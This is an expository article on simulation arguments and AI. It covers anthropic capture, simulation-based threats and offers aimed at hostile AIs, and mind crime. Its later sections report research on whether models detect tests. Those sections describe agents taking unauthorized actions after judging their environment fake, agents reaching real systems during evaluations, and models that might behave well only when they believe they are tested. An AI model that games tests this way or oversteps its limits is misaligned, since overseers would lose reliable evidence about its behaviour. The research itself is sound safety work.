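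### Capturing an AI

People could use the same method against an AI. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested promising that if people ever have a friendly superintelligence, they will simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead. They would let a simulated AI finish whatever calculation it cared about only if it gave up its plan to destroy humanity. A real hostile AI that knew of the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of these simulations.

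The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in 2014 under the name *anthropic capture*. If an AI believes that most simulated AIs in its position get a reward for cooperating, it may cooperate even when it could take over the world. Bostrom pointed out that this belief can influence the AI even if the simulators don't exist.

*Probable environment hacking*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an attack on an AI's beliefs instead of its incentives. Suppose we build an AI to do what its programmers want, and it identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of AIs that ours can't distinguish from itself. The most probable cause of the keystrokes would then be the superintelligence's simulation, and our AI might start to serve whatever "programmers" the superintelligence had put in the simulation.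 With nine simulations for every real AI, our AI would be 90% confident that its programmers were simulated.

No signal has to reach our AI, because the AI does the damage itself by reasoning about what the superintelligence would do. The article expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI uses naturalized induction, or something similar, to reason about the causes of its observations.
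2. It thinks distant superintelligences probably care about what happens here and follow a logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT.
3. Its goals depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that others can exploit.

The article recommends that most AIs not think about distant superintelligences at all. It also suggests requiring a check through a direct input to the AI, such as a switch that people can press. A distant superintelligence can't control what the AI believes about that input, because people can trigger it themselves.

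### When there is no simulated agent

The nine-to-one calculation assumes that all nine runs are instances of the agent. Suppose Armstrong's AI predicts the listener with a statistical model or a proof. Neither contains anyone who hears the message and wonders who she is, so the listener can't be inside one, and there is nobody to torture. If she knows this, the threat gives her no reason to comply, however accurate the prediction is.

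The answer is less clear if the AI uses coarse simulations. If the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that she could be one of these, she is in much the same position as when she thought there was a 10% chance that the AI had run nine detailed ones. Her estimate depends on what she counts as an instance. A behaviorist who counts anything with the right inputs and outputs would have to take even a threat to a look-up table seriously.

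A party can also use a prediction just to decide whether a threat is worth making. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the prediction runs an instance of the threatened agent, because a proof that the listener would yield is as useful to the AI as a million simulations of her yielding.

### Refusing as a policy

An agent can respond by refusing all such threats. One early commenter on Armstrong's thought experiment said he would switch the AI off at once, so that any AI able to simulate him would know the threat was pointless. Refusing works equally well against a party that predicts him by proof, because it only needs to know that he would refuse.

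The value of a policy of refusing depends on how many parties would carry out the threat anyway. Suppose a party will certainly threaten the listener if it predicts she would yield. If it predicts she would refuse, it still runs the nine simulations and punishes them with probability m, by mistake or out of stubbornness. If she cares equally about all ten instances beforehand, a policy of yielding leads to a loss of S, and a policy of refusing leads to an average loss of 9 × m × L. When L equals S, refusing is better if m is below 1/9.

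Once she has heard the threat, CDT and FDT can disagree about what she should do, as they do about the agent who can see the bomb. Refusing now can't causally affect the AI's earlier decision to threaten her, so CDT recommends yielding if L is more than S/9. But if the AI first ran a trial simulation to find out whether the threat would work, she might be in that trial, where refusing would make the AI give up its plan. This gives even a follower of CDT some reason to refuse. She doesn't have this reason if the AI used a proof instead, because there was no trial. FDT can recommend refusing in both cases, because the AI's decision to make the threat depends on what her decision function outputs.

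The AI could try to defeat the policy by committing itself to punish refusal regardless of what it predicts. The advantage then seems to go to whichever side makes its commitment known first, and the threatened side may be able to do so. A commenter on Nelson's proposal suggested that a hostile AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would see it do this and would gain nothing by threatening it.

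### An offer of ten planets

An agent that refuses threats may still accept offers. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that humanity, if it builds a superintelligence that shares human values, should later simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds but leaves the people on Earth alone and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

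Suppose a real AI wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't know whether it is simulated. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare Earth if it thinks the probability that it is simulated is above 1/11.

This sets a minimum on how many planets humanity has to give away. Suppose that a share w of civilizations succeed and run n simulations each, while a hostile AI takes over in the rest. If the AI counts instances equally, it accepts when n × w × 10 is greater than 1 − w. Each successful civilization therefore has to give away more than (1 − w)/w planets in total, however many simulations it runs. This threshold is one planet if half of civilizations succeed, but about a million if one in a million does.

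In comments that Matolcsi discusses, Nate Soares argued that success may be extremely unlikely. If it depended on 75 coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the trade would require 2⁷⁵ planets, or about 4 × 10²². Matolcsi doubts that success is that unlikely. He adds that we could count all the ways history might have gone over the past 200 years, not only the ways it might go from now on.

Soares also objected that the survivors would have to guess what the AI wanted, which might be giant gold obelisks rather than paperclips. Matolcsi answers that they can give the planets to the simulated AI, which knows what it wants. This answer requires an instance of the AI. If the survivors had only proved that the AI would spare Earth, there would be no AI to receive the planets, and they would have to work out what it wanted and make it themselves.

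Matolcsi considers his proposal essentially the same as *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can't affect each other but can predict each other. But the two differ for an AI that follows causal decision theory, which has a reason to accept if it might be in the simulation, but not if the survivors predict its choice with a proof. An AI that follows functional decision theory could accept in either case.

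It is not always clear whether the proposal is an offer or a threat. Matolcsi would give AIs that mainly want to survive at most a 25% chance of survival if they don't cooperate. For a simulated AI, that is a gain compared with never having existed. But a real AI that would otherwise have been safe now has to worry about being switched off, which looks much more like a threat. So even an agent that firmly refuses threats has to decide whether to compare its prospects with those of the original AI or with never having existed.

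### Caring only about the real world

Bostrom noted that some AIs would pay little attention to the possibility of being simulated. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can probably make far more of them in the real world than in a simulation. Suppose one act gains it 1,000 paperclips only if it is real, and another gains it 1 paperclip only if it is simulated. Even with a 90% chance of being simulated, it expects 100 paperclips from the first act and 0.9 from the second. An AI with a modest goal, such as making 45 virtual paperclips, could fully achieve it in a simulation, so it has no such reason to discount the possibility of being in one.

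An agent could go further and give no weight to anything that happens inside a simulation. Armstrong's threat would then fail however many copies were simulated, because the agent would not care if they were tortured. But few people could be so indifferent to their own torture. The reply also fails against Matolcsi's proposal, which offers real planets, and against ordinary extortion. If someone can predict by any method that an agent would give in, they can threaten something real that the agent values, and no instance of the agent has to run.

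### The cost of a convincing simulation

Armstrong's AI knows the listener only through conversation, which gives it very little information for reconstructing her mind. It might instead simulate people with invented memories who think their lives are normal. If the listener suspects that her own memories are invented, then for all she knows she is one of those people. To influence her, the AI then needs only an instance of someone she might be, rather than of the original listener. Such simulations might be useless for predicting what the original listener will do.

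Fooling a superintelligence would be much harder. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a plan to train an AI in larger and larger simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. The page argues that the AI could tell when it had, because reality is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist and responds to the AI in ways that are hard to fake. For example, if the AI made a brilliant stock trade, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow within a day.

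Matolcsi agrees that people couldn't fool such an AI with present technology, but he thinks a civilization that had spread across the universe could. If necessary, it could let life evolve on real planets and watch. He also requires the AI to change its code before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, so the simulation only has to fool a young AI.

A party might save computation by only pretending to simulate the agent. *Probable environment hacking* notes that the distant superintelligence would prefer to have our AI expect the simulations without actually running them. It only needs to predict that expecting them will make our AI comply. An agent that believes in the simulations can therefore be influenced even if good simulations take a lot of computation. However, an agent that understands the superintelligence's motives should suspect a bluff, and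 will be hard to influence unless it can tell that the simulations are real. Matolcsi hopes that his public promise to run the simulations will give a future AI some evidence that they are real.

Even an agent convinced that it is simulated has to work out what the simulators want. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom suggests that simulators may be among the powers whose preferences dominate the cosmos, and that humility toward such powers may be appropriate. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* responds to proposals like Matolcsi's by arguing that simulators have no particular reason to favor AIs that treat people well, and that some might want the opposite. Matolcsi thinks that humanity's descendants have a better reason than most to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and that they would probably care how AIs treat people. *A testable framework for AI alignment*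 (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview based on the simulation hypothesis and testing whether it makes them less deceptive.

If different simulators want different things, their threats can cancel out. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences just like his and each facing torture if it surrendered. If 99 brains will suffer for surrendering and only one duplicate will suffer for refusing, he has a strong reason to refuse. The Force could then make thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could make millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

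## Could predicting a person create a person?

Armstrong's AI simulates people so that it can threaten them. A predictor might also create people by accident, just by trying to be accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that an AI's best models of the people around it might themselves be people.

He compares this with the way astronomers learned to predict the planets. Their early models used cycles and epicycles and did not much resemble the solar system. Later models based on gravity were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but these models had to follow simplified versions of the planets from moment to moment. An accurate model of Yudkowsky might similarly have to follow his thinking. If someone asked this model who it was and whether it was conscious, it would reply that it was Eliezer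 Yudkowsky and seemed to have subjective experiences, for much the same reasons that he would.

A predictor would probably run many such models. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes a machine trying to predict a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. It might model thousands or millions of possible versions of Fred and delete those that didn't fit new evidence. If the models are people, the machine makes some of them suffer and then kills them. Bostrom calls moral harm that an AI does within its own computations *mind crime*. The victims could far outnumber the people the AI was trying to predict. *Mindcrime* suggests that even mundane tasks might involve some risk, because understanding the instructions on a toaster oven means working out what their writer had in mind.

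### A test with one-sided errors

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a *nonperson predicate*, a test the AI applies to a program before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs but must never clear a program that is a person. The proof-based predictor in Newcomb's problem also errs in only one direction.

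Clearing a model that is a person is a much worse error than flagging a harmless one. If the test flags a harmless model, the AI has to use another one and may predict someone slightly less well, whereas a person the test clears may suffer and die. Even a low rate of wrongly cleared people could be terrible, because the AI may consider so many models. If a trillion of them were people and the test missed one in a million, it would miss a million people.

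Tests that never clear a person are also easy to combine. Yudkowsky imagines a toolbox of them, in which a program is safe to run if any one test clears it. With fallible tests, adding more would raise the risk of clearing a person. If ten tests each wrongly cleared 1% of people, and their errors were independent, almost 10% of people would get past at least one.

A nonperson predicate doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, since we only need to know some conditions that rule a person out. Yudkowsky suspects this helps less than it seems to, because in practice we can't resolve only half of our confusion about consciousness. He said he had only trivial tests to offer. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives an example: "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". This rule would never classify a person as a nonperson, but it would also prevent the AI from running any programs.

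### Which models could the test clear?

Some predictors look easy to clear. Neal's group-based predictor stores how often each of 16 groups takes one box, and a list of 16 percentages isn't a person under any plausible theory. A simple model of the Sun and eight planets needs to track only 54 numbers, three for each body's position and three for its velocity. If the program stores each number to a fixed number of digits, the test could presumably clear it too.

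The test couldn't clear every model of gravity, though. Arbital points out that an enormous system of bodies could encode a computer that runs a person. So the test could clear only models below a certain size, and a detailed model of a human being might well be larger than that.

A test that examined only Block's finished look-up table could correctly rule out a person there and still miss any harm its programmers did by simulating Aunt Bertha to write the table's conversations.

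The models that are most useful for predicting people are often the hardest to rule out as people, because the details that make them accurate often make them more like people. Suppose Fred is deciding whether to call his brother. A model that includes only his age and city will predict him poorly. A better model might include the fact that he resents something his brother said. An even better one might work out which memories are likely to come to mind as he hesitates and how each affects his mood. At some point, the model may have something like Fred's resentment, not just a record of it.

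An AI that searches for accurate models would also tend to find any mistakes in the test. If the test wrongly cleared some unusual way of simulating a person in detail, that kind of simulation might well be the most accurate model the AI could run, so the AI would be likely to choose it. Arbital calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. For example, a test for recognizable memories and feelings might find none in Krumm and Müller's coded simulation, because almost all of its memory is in code.

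The test also cannot work by running a program and asking it whether it is conscious. A commenter on Arbital noted that if the program is a person, running it has already created that person.

A good model might leave out too much to be conscious. For example, it could work with probabilities over many possible Freds and never follow any one of them. Yudkowsky replies that this would be very convenient, but asks how anyone could know it. An element that the AI labels "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the whole system may still be sentient. This reply shows only that such a model might be a person, but that is enough reason for the test to return "don't know".

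### Asking the AI for help

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the AI could reason about a flagged model without running it. In some cases, a short proof might show what a simulated Fred would do, but checking a proof that went through his thoughts one by one might amount to running him. The commenter conceded that the AI's reasoning about the model would also have to pass the test.

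Another idea is to ask an advanced AI to design the test. Arbital objects that the AI might need the test before it could design it, because it might simulate people thinking to find out how they would define personhood after a thousand years of thought.

A commenter called Paul found this implausible. He argued that even a basic understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough for an AI to infer that Yudkowsky wouldn't want it to simulate him in full, and that it could ask people about doubtful cases or avoid them. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could record many of his remarks and still be unable to apply them to computer programs. Present language models give Paul's view some support, because they can discuss such questions after learning from text, without a scan of any philosopher's brain. But this is reassuring only if predicting a philosopher's words doesn't already create a mind.

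### Would a simulation feel anything?

According to functionalism, mental states are defined by how they respond to the world, affect one another and lead to behavior. If so, a simulation that reproduced all of this would have the same experiences as the person simulated, whatever it was made of. Neal relied on this view when he assumed that the predictor's simulation would be conscious.

Functionalism's implications for coarse models are less clear. If only the broad relations among beliefs, desires and feelings matter, a fairly rough model of Fred could have all three, but if the timing of individual neurons matters, few practical predictors would create anyone. Functionalists also need to limit which physical states can count as playing which roles, because otherwise even the clock machine could be a person.

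On other views, consciousness depends on what a thing is made of or whether it is alive. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's case against the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. If Seth is right, a perfect simulation of Fred on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. Lewis's atom-for-atom replica would presumably still be a person, because it would be a living human being.

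Seth's view would make the nonperson predicate easy to write, since it could classify every program on a digital computer as a nonperson. But we would have to be extremely confident in that view to rely on the test. If there were a 1% chance that functionalism was true and that a trillion of the AI's models were people, the expected number of victims would be ten billion.

### Does a predicted character have its own mind?

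Alternatively, a predictor could have a mind while the people it predicts do not have minds of their own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do by attributing desires to her, such as a desire for order at court.

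Keeling and Street rely on *interpretationism*, the view that something has mental states if attributing them to it is the best way to predict its behavior. They conclude that the game involves two minds, not four, because we can predict everything the Queen does from Roberta's beliefs and desires, including her beliefs about the Queen. We can also use Roberta's beliefs and desires to predict what she does when she stops playing and starts arguing about the rules.

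They think the characters that language models produce are different, because there is no Roberta behind them. Several models may contribute to a single conversation, and even a single model seems to have no coherent psychology apart from the character. The user also doesn't merely imagine the character, as the castaway Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines that a volleyball called Wilson is his friend. If two people separately tried to predict Wilson's behavior from his supposed thoughts, nothing the ball did would bring them into agreement, whereas a chatbot's replies can show both people that their predictions were wrong. Keeling and Street conclude that these characters plausibly have minds, but take no position on whether they are conscious.

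Their argument has the odd implication that a superintelligent predictor with beliefs and desires is in Roberta's position, so the Fred it imagines may be no more a separate mind than the Queen is. This seems right if the imagined Fred does whatever the predictor believes Fred would do, but wrong if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of Fred's brain. What the simulated Fred does next would depend on that brain, and it could easily surprise the predictor.

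Interpretationism also seems too permissive about Block's machine. We could predict the machine's replies very well by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, so an interpretationist may have to accept that it has those beliefs.

*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) argues that a language model's characters are fictional, and that the model generates them without having their mental states. Its main argument is that nobody can explain how training would give the model those states. On this view, predicting what Fred will say doesn't create a person, just as writing a novel about him doesn't. The model could still have morally important states of its own.

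The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting companion behind a chatbot's replies. He argues that a data center in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia the next, with only a written record to connect them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply in *Where is the Mind?* that much more than the written record connects these steps. When a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), it also uses internal results from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

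Beckmann and Butlin think this supports identifying the mind, if there is one, with the model's run of a single conversation. They also take seriously two views that tie minds to the personas a model adopts. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his view, the same individual can continue if a different model takes over.

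The 64,000 connections are weaker evidence against Birch than they appear, because a second data center running the same model could recompute the earlier results from the written record. Even if Birch is right, predicting people could do harm. Keeling and Street read him as allowing that a model might have momentary mental states during a single step, and a subject that exists so briefly might still suffer.

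### A person who is nobody's copy

For mind crime, a model has to be a person, but not necessarily the person whose behavior the AI wants to predict. A model with Fred's temper but not his childhood, or one that combines traits from thousands of people to represent a typical voter, would be a new person if it were a person at all.

| | The model is a person | The model is not a person |
|---|---|---|
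| It is the same agent as the original | A faithful simulation of Fred, if functionalism is right | The same simulation, if only living things are conscious |
| It is a different agent | A coarse model that thinks and feels, but often chooses differently from Fred | Neal's list of 16 percentages |

The moral question can therefore have a different answer from the questions about decisions. If Fred knows that the predictor's model of him has no childhood memories, he can rule out being the model, but the model may still be a person who can suffer. If Seth is right, a faithful simulation of Fred can't suffer, but according to FDT, Fred should still take account of it.

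Some of Park and colleagues' replicas might be people without being copies of the participants. If Keeling and Street are right about characters, a replica given only demographic facts about a participant might have a mind, but that mind would hardly be the participant's.

Deleting an inaccurate copy could be worse than deleting an exact one. If an AI deletes an exact copy of Fred after a minute, Fred still has all of the copy's memories except those of that minute, so some people would consider the loss small. But nobody else has the memories and character of a model that differs greatly from Fred, so deleting it would be more like an ordinary death. Arbital mentions that such models could be stored instead of deleted. This might avoid the deaths, but it wouldn't help a model that was miserable while it ran.

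## How do AI systems reason about being modeled or simulated?

Developers routinely run copies of AI systems to find out what they will do, although nobody can yet predict a person this way. Neal points out that if a digital participant in Newcomb's problem deliberates in artificial surroundings, with no video from the outside world, a copy run beforehand can receive exactly the same inputs, which makes the prediction perfect.

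It is unclear whether two identical runs are two agents or one. If they are two conscious beings, Neal asks, does a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also contain two? If they are one, would a barely perceptible difference in some colors be enough to make a second? He also asks whether the answer matters. It could matter to an AI that is estimating whether it is being tested. Suppose developers run an AI 99 times in a test and once in real use, with identical inputs. If each run counts separately, the AI should be 99% confident that it is in the test. If identical runs are one being, that estimate doesn't apply, because the AI is in both the test and real use until its inputs differ.

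### Which models of an AI are instances of it?

An exact copy of an AI agent must have the same language model, quantization (how coarsely the developer rounds the model's parameters), prompt, and coordinating software, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). Even exact copies can give different answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

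Other things can model an AI without copying it. The verdicts below are inferences from the criteria the robot in the laboratory could use to find itself.

| What models the AI | Is it an instance of the AI? |
|---|---|
| An exact copy under test | Yes, under every criterion |
| An earlier or smaller model | Not if the internal steps have to match; for a behaviorist, only as far as its answers match |
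| A monitor trained on the AI's outputs | No, because it classifies the outputs and doesn't produce them |
| Another AI reasoning about it in words | Usually not, unless it works through the AI's computation step by step |

An earlier model may give many of the same answers as a newer one because both learned from similar text. It is therefore a good correlate, like nationality in MacAskill's example, but its answers would have been the same if the newer model had turned out differently. If developers train a smaller model to imitate the AI, its answers do depend on what the AI did during that training. The monitor also depends on the AI's past outputs, much as the look-up table depends on past runs. An AI reasoning in words is harder to classify when it is the same model as its target, because it might reuse the target's mechanism, as in the self-prediction experiments.

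Running an exact copy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Testers usually invent the emails, files and users that the copy encounters, so they run the right program on a different input. Someone who ran the Collatz agent on 26 to find out what it would do on 27 would wrongly predict that it takes one box. How well a test predicts an AI's behavior in real use therefore depends on whether the AI responds to the differences between the test and real use.

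### Questions about Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. The current version, DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, while the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's creators think a perfect or near-perfect score is possible.

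The main early result was that more capable models tended to favor EDT over CDT. Kundu and colleagues credit this finding to Oesterheld's group and report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

EDT and FDT usually give the same answer on this dataset, so favoring EDT mostly means rejecting CDT. Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Excluding 16 whose answers also depend on other things, 17 remained. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of those 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of them.

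One of the 16 questions shows how hard attitudes are to measure. In it, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that acts more in line with causal decision theory (CDT) than evidential decision theory (EDT), and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could easily agree that no warning is necessary.

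When asked directly for the correct decision theory, newer models often name functional decision theory (FDT). *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. A model's stated theory can also change as a side effect of training on games. In the post's main experiment, another model, Kimi K2.6, was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin.

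An informal comparison, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that the major models all take one box in Newcomb's problem. It suggests that they may have learned this from people who write about decision theory online. If so, their answers are weak evidence about how they would decide in an unfamiliar case. The answers also don't show whether the models consider that they might be simulated, since some arguments for taking one box rely on that possibility and others don't.

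Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, measures this kind of reasoning in longer interactions. AI investigators ran about 4,100 investigations of each model. One of the scores measured how far a model considered only the direct causal effects of its actions when less ordinary considerations could apply. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as earlier models.

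### Playing against a similar AI

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models play a prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other player is to them. The stated similarity ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and each model made ten decisions at each level.

| Model | How often it cooperated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0% similarity and always at 100% |
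| Claude Haiku 4.5 | At most 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then falling to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never, at any level |
| GPT-4o | Some of the time at every level, rising slowly |

GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, so it defected even at 100%. Other models treated the score as the probability that both players would do the same thing. They then had to assume something about what the other player does when the choices don't match. We can see why this matters by using the payoffs in Critch's prisoner's dilemma and writing x for the score:

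- If the other player defects whenever it isn't matching, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is better when x is above 50%.
- If the other player does the opposite whenever it isn't matching, cooperating is still worth 2x, but defecting is worth x + 3(1 − x). Cooperating is better only when x is above 75%.

Most models made the first assumption, though a few responses made the second. The models often appealed to individual gain at every level, and they rarely appealed to the total welfare of both players. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so largely because they thought it would benefit them.

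The models were not very careful about the evidence for similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. A follower of EDT or FDT should care about how a score was produced, because a random score is not evidence about whether two decisions are connected.

Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), whose work Kundu and colleagues cite, found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason to the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model. Being the same model is also an imperfect test because copies with different prompts may reach different conclusions and different models may reach the same one.

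### Can models recognize a test?

A model can respond to being tested only if it can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including conversations and longer coding tasks. The models read these records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction seemed to have "emerged naturally". The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

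They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. On an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), the top scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

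Some of this ability may have little to do with recognizing tests. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the models' ratings of real interactions came from which AI was involved. Every model rated interactions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. A set of real interactions drawn mostly from one AI could therefore raise or lower the scores even if the models were no better or worse at recognizing tests.

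Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models detect tests unprompted, since a model that can't detect a test when asked probably won't do so without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Recognizing typical tests also doesn't mean a model should often believe it is in one. Suppose some feature appears in 80% of tests and 20% of real interactions, and only 1% of a model's interactions are tests. When the model sees the feature, the probability that it is being tested is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. If half of its interactions were tests, the probability would be 80%. A model that doesn't know how often it is tested therefore can't use the feature to reach a confident belief about whether it is being tested.

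### Awareness that models don't express

Researchers also measure test awareness by counting how often models mention it unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. Different tests can give conflicting results, though. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more of this awareness than in other recent models, while results from the auditing tool Petri indicated less.

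Counting mentions misses whatever a model represents internally but doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes Anthropic's attempt to read this from the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, the activity suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested. A breakdown by individual turn gave these results:

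| Sign of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Only in internal activity | 6.5% |
| Only in the text | 0.8% |

Awareness appeared only internally about eight times as often as it appeared only in the text. The 29% is compatible with the much lower per-turn figures because a transcript contains many turns.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also found significant awareness, which the model did not always express. Awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in real use. Training plausibly encourages this awareness because a grader scores the model's work there.

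To study Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. In one test, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, but the tool's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a grader. In other transcripts, the output suggested that the model regarded its environment as fake and then took an unauthorized action anyway. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common either pattern is.

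*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s System Card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, partly because reading its reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. It also notes that many of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

It is harder to find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Researchers can suppress the internal patterns associated with that awareness and run the tests again. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some bad behavior, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic considers two explanations possible. One is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. The other is that considering whether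 a request is a test helps the model recognize suspicious requests, in which case it might do the same in real use and behave just as well.

### Did agents mistake the real world for a simulation?

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems, possibly because they thought those systems were part of the test. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations." This reason does not address what the models believed about their surroundings.

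In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added a measure of how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. When investigators convinced each model that it was in a simulation, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm. Anthropic also measured motivated reasoning, which includes cases where a model convinces itself that part of its environment is simulated because that would make its task easier.

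These measurements show that some models will act on such a belief in an invented scenario, but they can't establish what happened in the incidents. An agent might reach a real system because it thinks the system is simulated, because it never considers the question, or because it knows the system is real and continues anyway. The incidents are evidence of mistaken belief only if the agents' reasoning or internal activity supports that explanation over the others.

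### Should an AI act the same way in tests and in real use?

One argument for acting the same way in tests and in real use is that an AI can rarely be certain nothing real is at stake. Suppose a shortcut gains an agent 1 unit of value in a test but does 1,000 units of harm if the system is real. The agent should avoid the shortcut if the chance that the system is real exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Even an agent that is 99% confident it is in a test should avoid it, because the remaining 1% is about ten times that threshold.

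This argument fails if the agent is confident enough that it is in a test. At 99.99% confidence, the shortcut has a positive expected value. But an agent that benefits from concluding it is in a test has reason to distrust its estimate. If its reasoning is wrong even once in 500 such cases, avoiding the shortcut is better. A fixed rule against the shortcut also gives the agent less incentive to convince itself that its surroundings are fake.

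Neal mentions but sets aside the possibility that the whole of Newcomb's problem is unreal, with no participant or money anywhere. This possibility needn't change the agent's choice. If nothing depends on the choice with probability u, CDT's gain from one-boxing falls from $499,500 to (1 − u) × $499,500, which is still positive. An agent that cares only about real consequences can therefore ignore the cases without any. It can't ignore them if the simulation offers something it wants, such as a higher score.

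Behaving the same way in tests and in real use also makes tests informative. Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, so a model that behaves well only during tests misleads the people who rely on those results. An AI that wants people to be well informed therefore has a strong reason to behave consistently, while an AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

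Under functional decision theory (FDT), an AI that can't distinguish a test from real use receives the same input in both, so its decision function gives the same output (or the same probabilities, if it randomizes). If it can distinguish them, the inputs differ, and it can choose a different act for each. An FDT agent could do the same in Newcomb's problem if the simulated room had a sign in it that the real room lacked. An AI with harmful goals could likewise behave well in tests and pursue those goals in real use.

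The threat of being simulated doesn't guarantee good behavior either. An AI that behaves well only because it might be in a test has a reason to stop once it is confident that it isn't, just as the agents in Kovařík and colleagues' recursive game would defect if they knew they were real.

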